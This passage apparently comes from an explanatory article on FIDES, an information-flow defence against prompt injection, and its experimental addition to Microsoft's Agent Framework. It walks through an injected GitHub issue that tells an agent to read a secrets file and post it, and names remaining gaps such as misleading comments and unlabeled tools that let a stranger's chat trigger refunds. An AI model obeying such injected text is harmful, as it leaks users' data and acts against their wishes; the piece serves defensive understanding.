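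A better model reduces the second problem. With OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models would probably do better, though the researchers didn't test any.

A better model can't remove the loss when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in an outside text. In many of the banking tasks, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the checks block the payment once the agent has read the file. The researchers classified the right sequence of actions as dependent on outside data in 44% of the banking tasks but only 5% of the office tasks. The shop would lose little when its agent looks up a delivery date, but a lot if employees wanted it to do whatever a supplier requests by email.

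FIDES also doesn't stop every leak. An attacker who can see which tools the agent calls, or in what order, may be able to infer something about the private data that led to those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because preventing it would essentially bar the agent from any publicly visible action after it read something confidential.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains FIDES using the example of an agent that sorts GitHub issues and can read files, change files and post comments.

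Suppose a stranger writes an issue instructing the agent to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment. When the agent reads the issue, the harness marks everything that follows as untrusted. The agent obeys and opens the file, which the harness allows. But the harness blocks the comment, because it would make the file's private contents public, and can ask a person to decide. The harness would also block an attempt to change a file, because the tool for changing files doesn't accept untrusted input.

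In this example, the harness blocks the comment because of the secrets. Microsoft also writes that the agent can't post any comment after reading an untrusted issue, but the settings in its example limit comments only by confidentiality. If no other limit applies, a hijacked agent could still post a false or misleading comment that contains no secrets.

By default, the feature also hides untrusted text from the main model and has a quarantined model process it. This makes the main model harder to hijack, but the agent works from summaries and needs an extra model call. Without this setting, one untrusted issue normally makes the rest of the run untrusted. The shop's support agent starts with a customer's email, so nearly its whole run would be untrusted.

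Developers also have to label each source themselves. Microsoft's framework treats an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. If the shop added a customer chat to its agent and forgot the label, a stranger's message could trigger a refund without any check, though the harness would still block the same request in an email.
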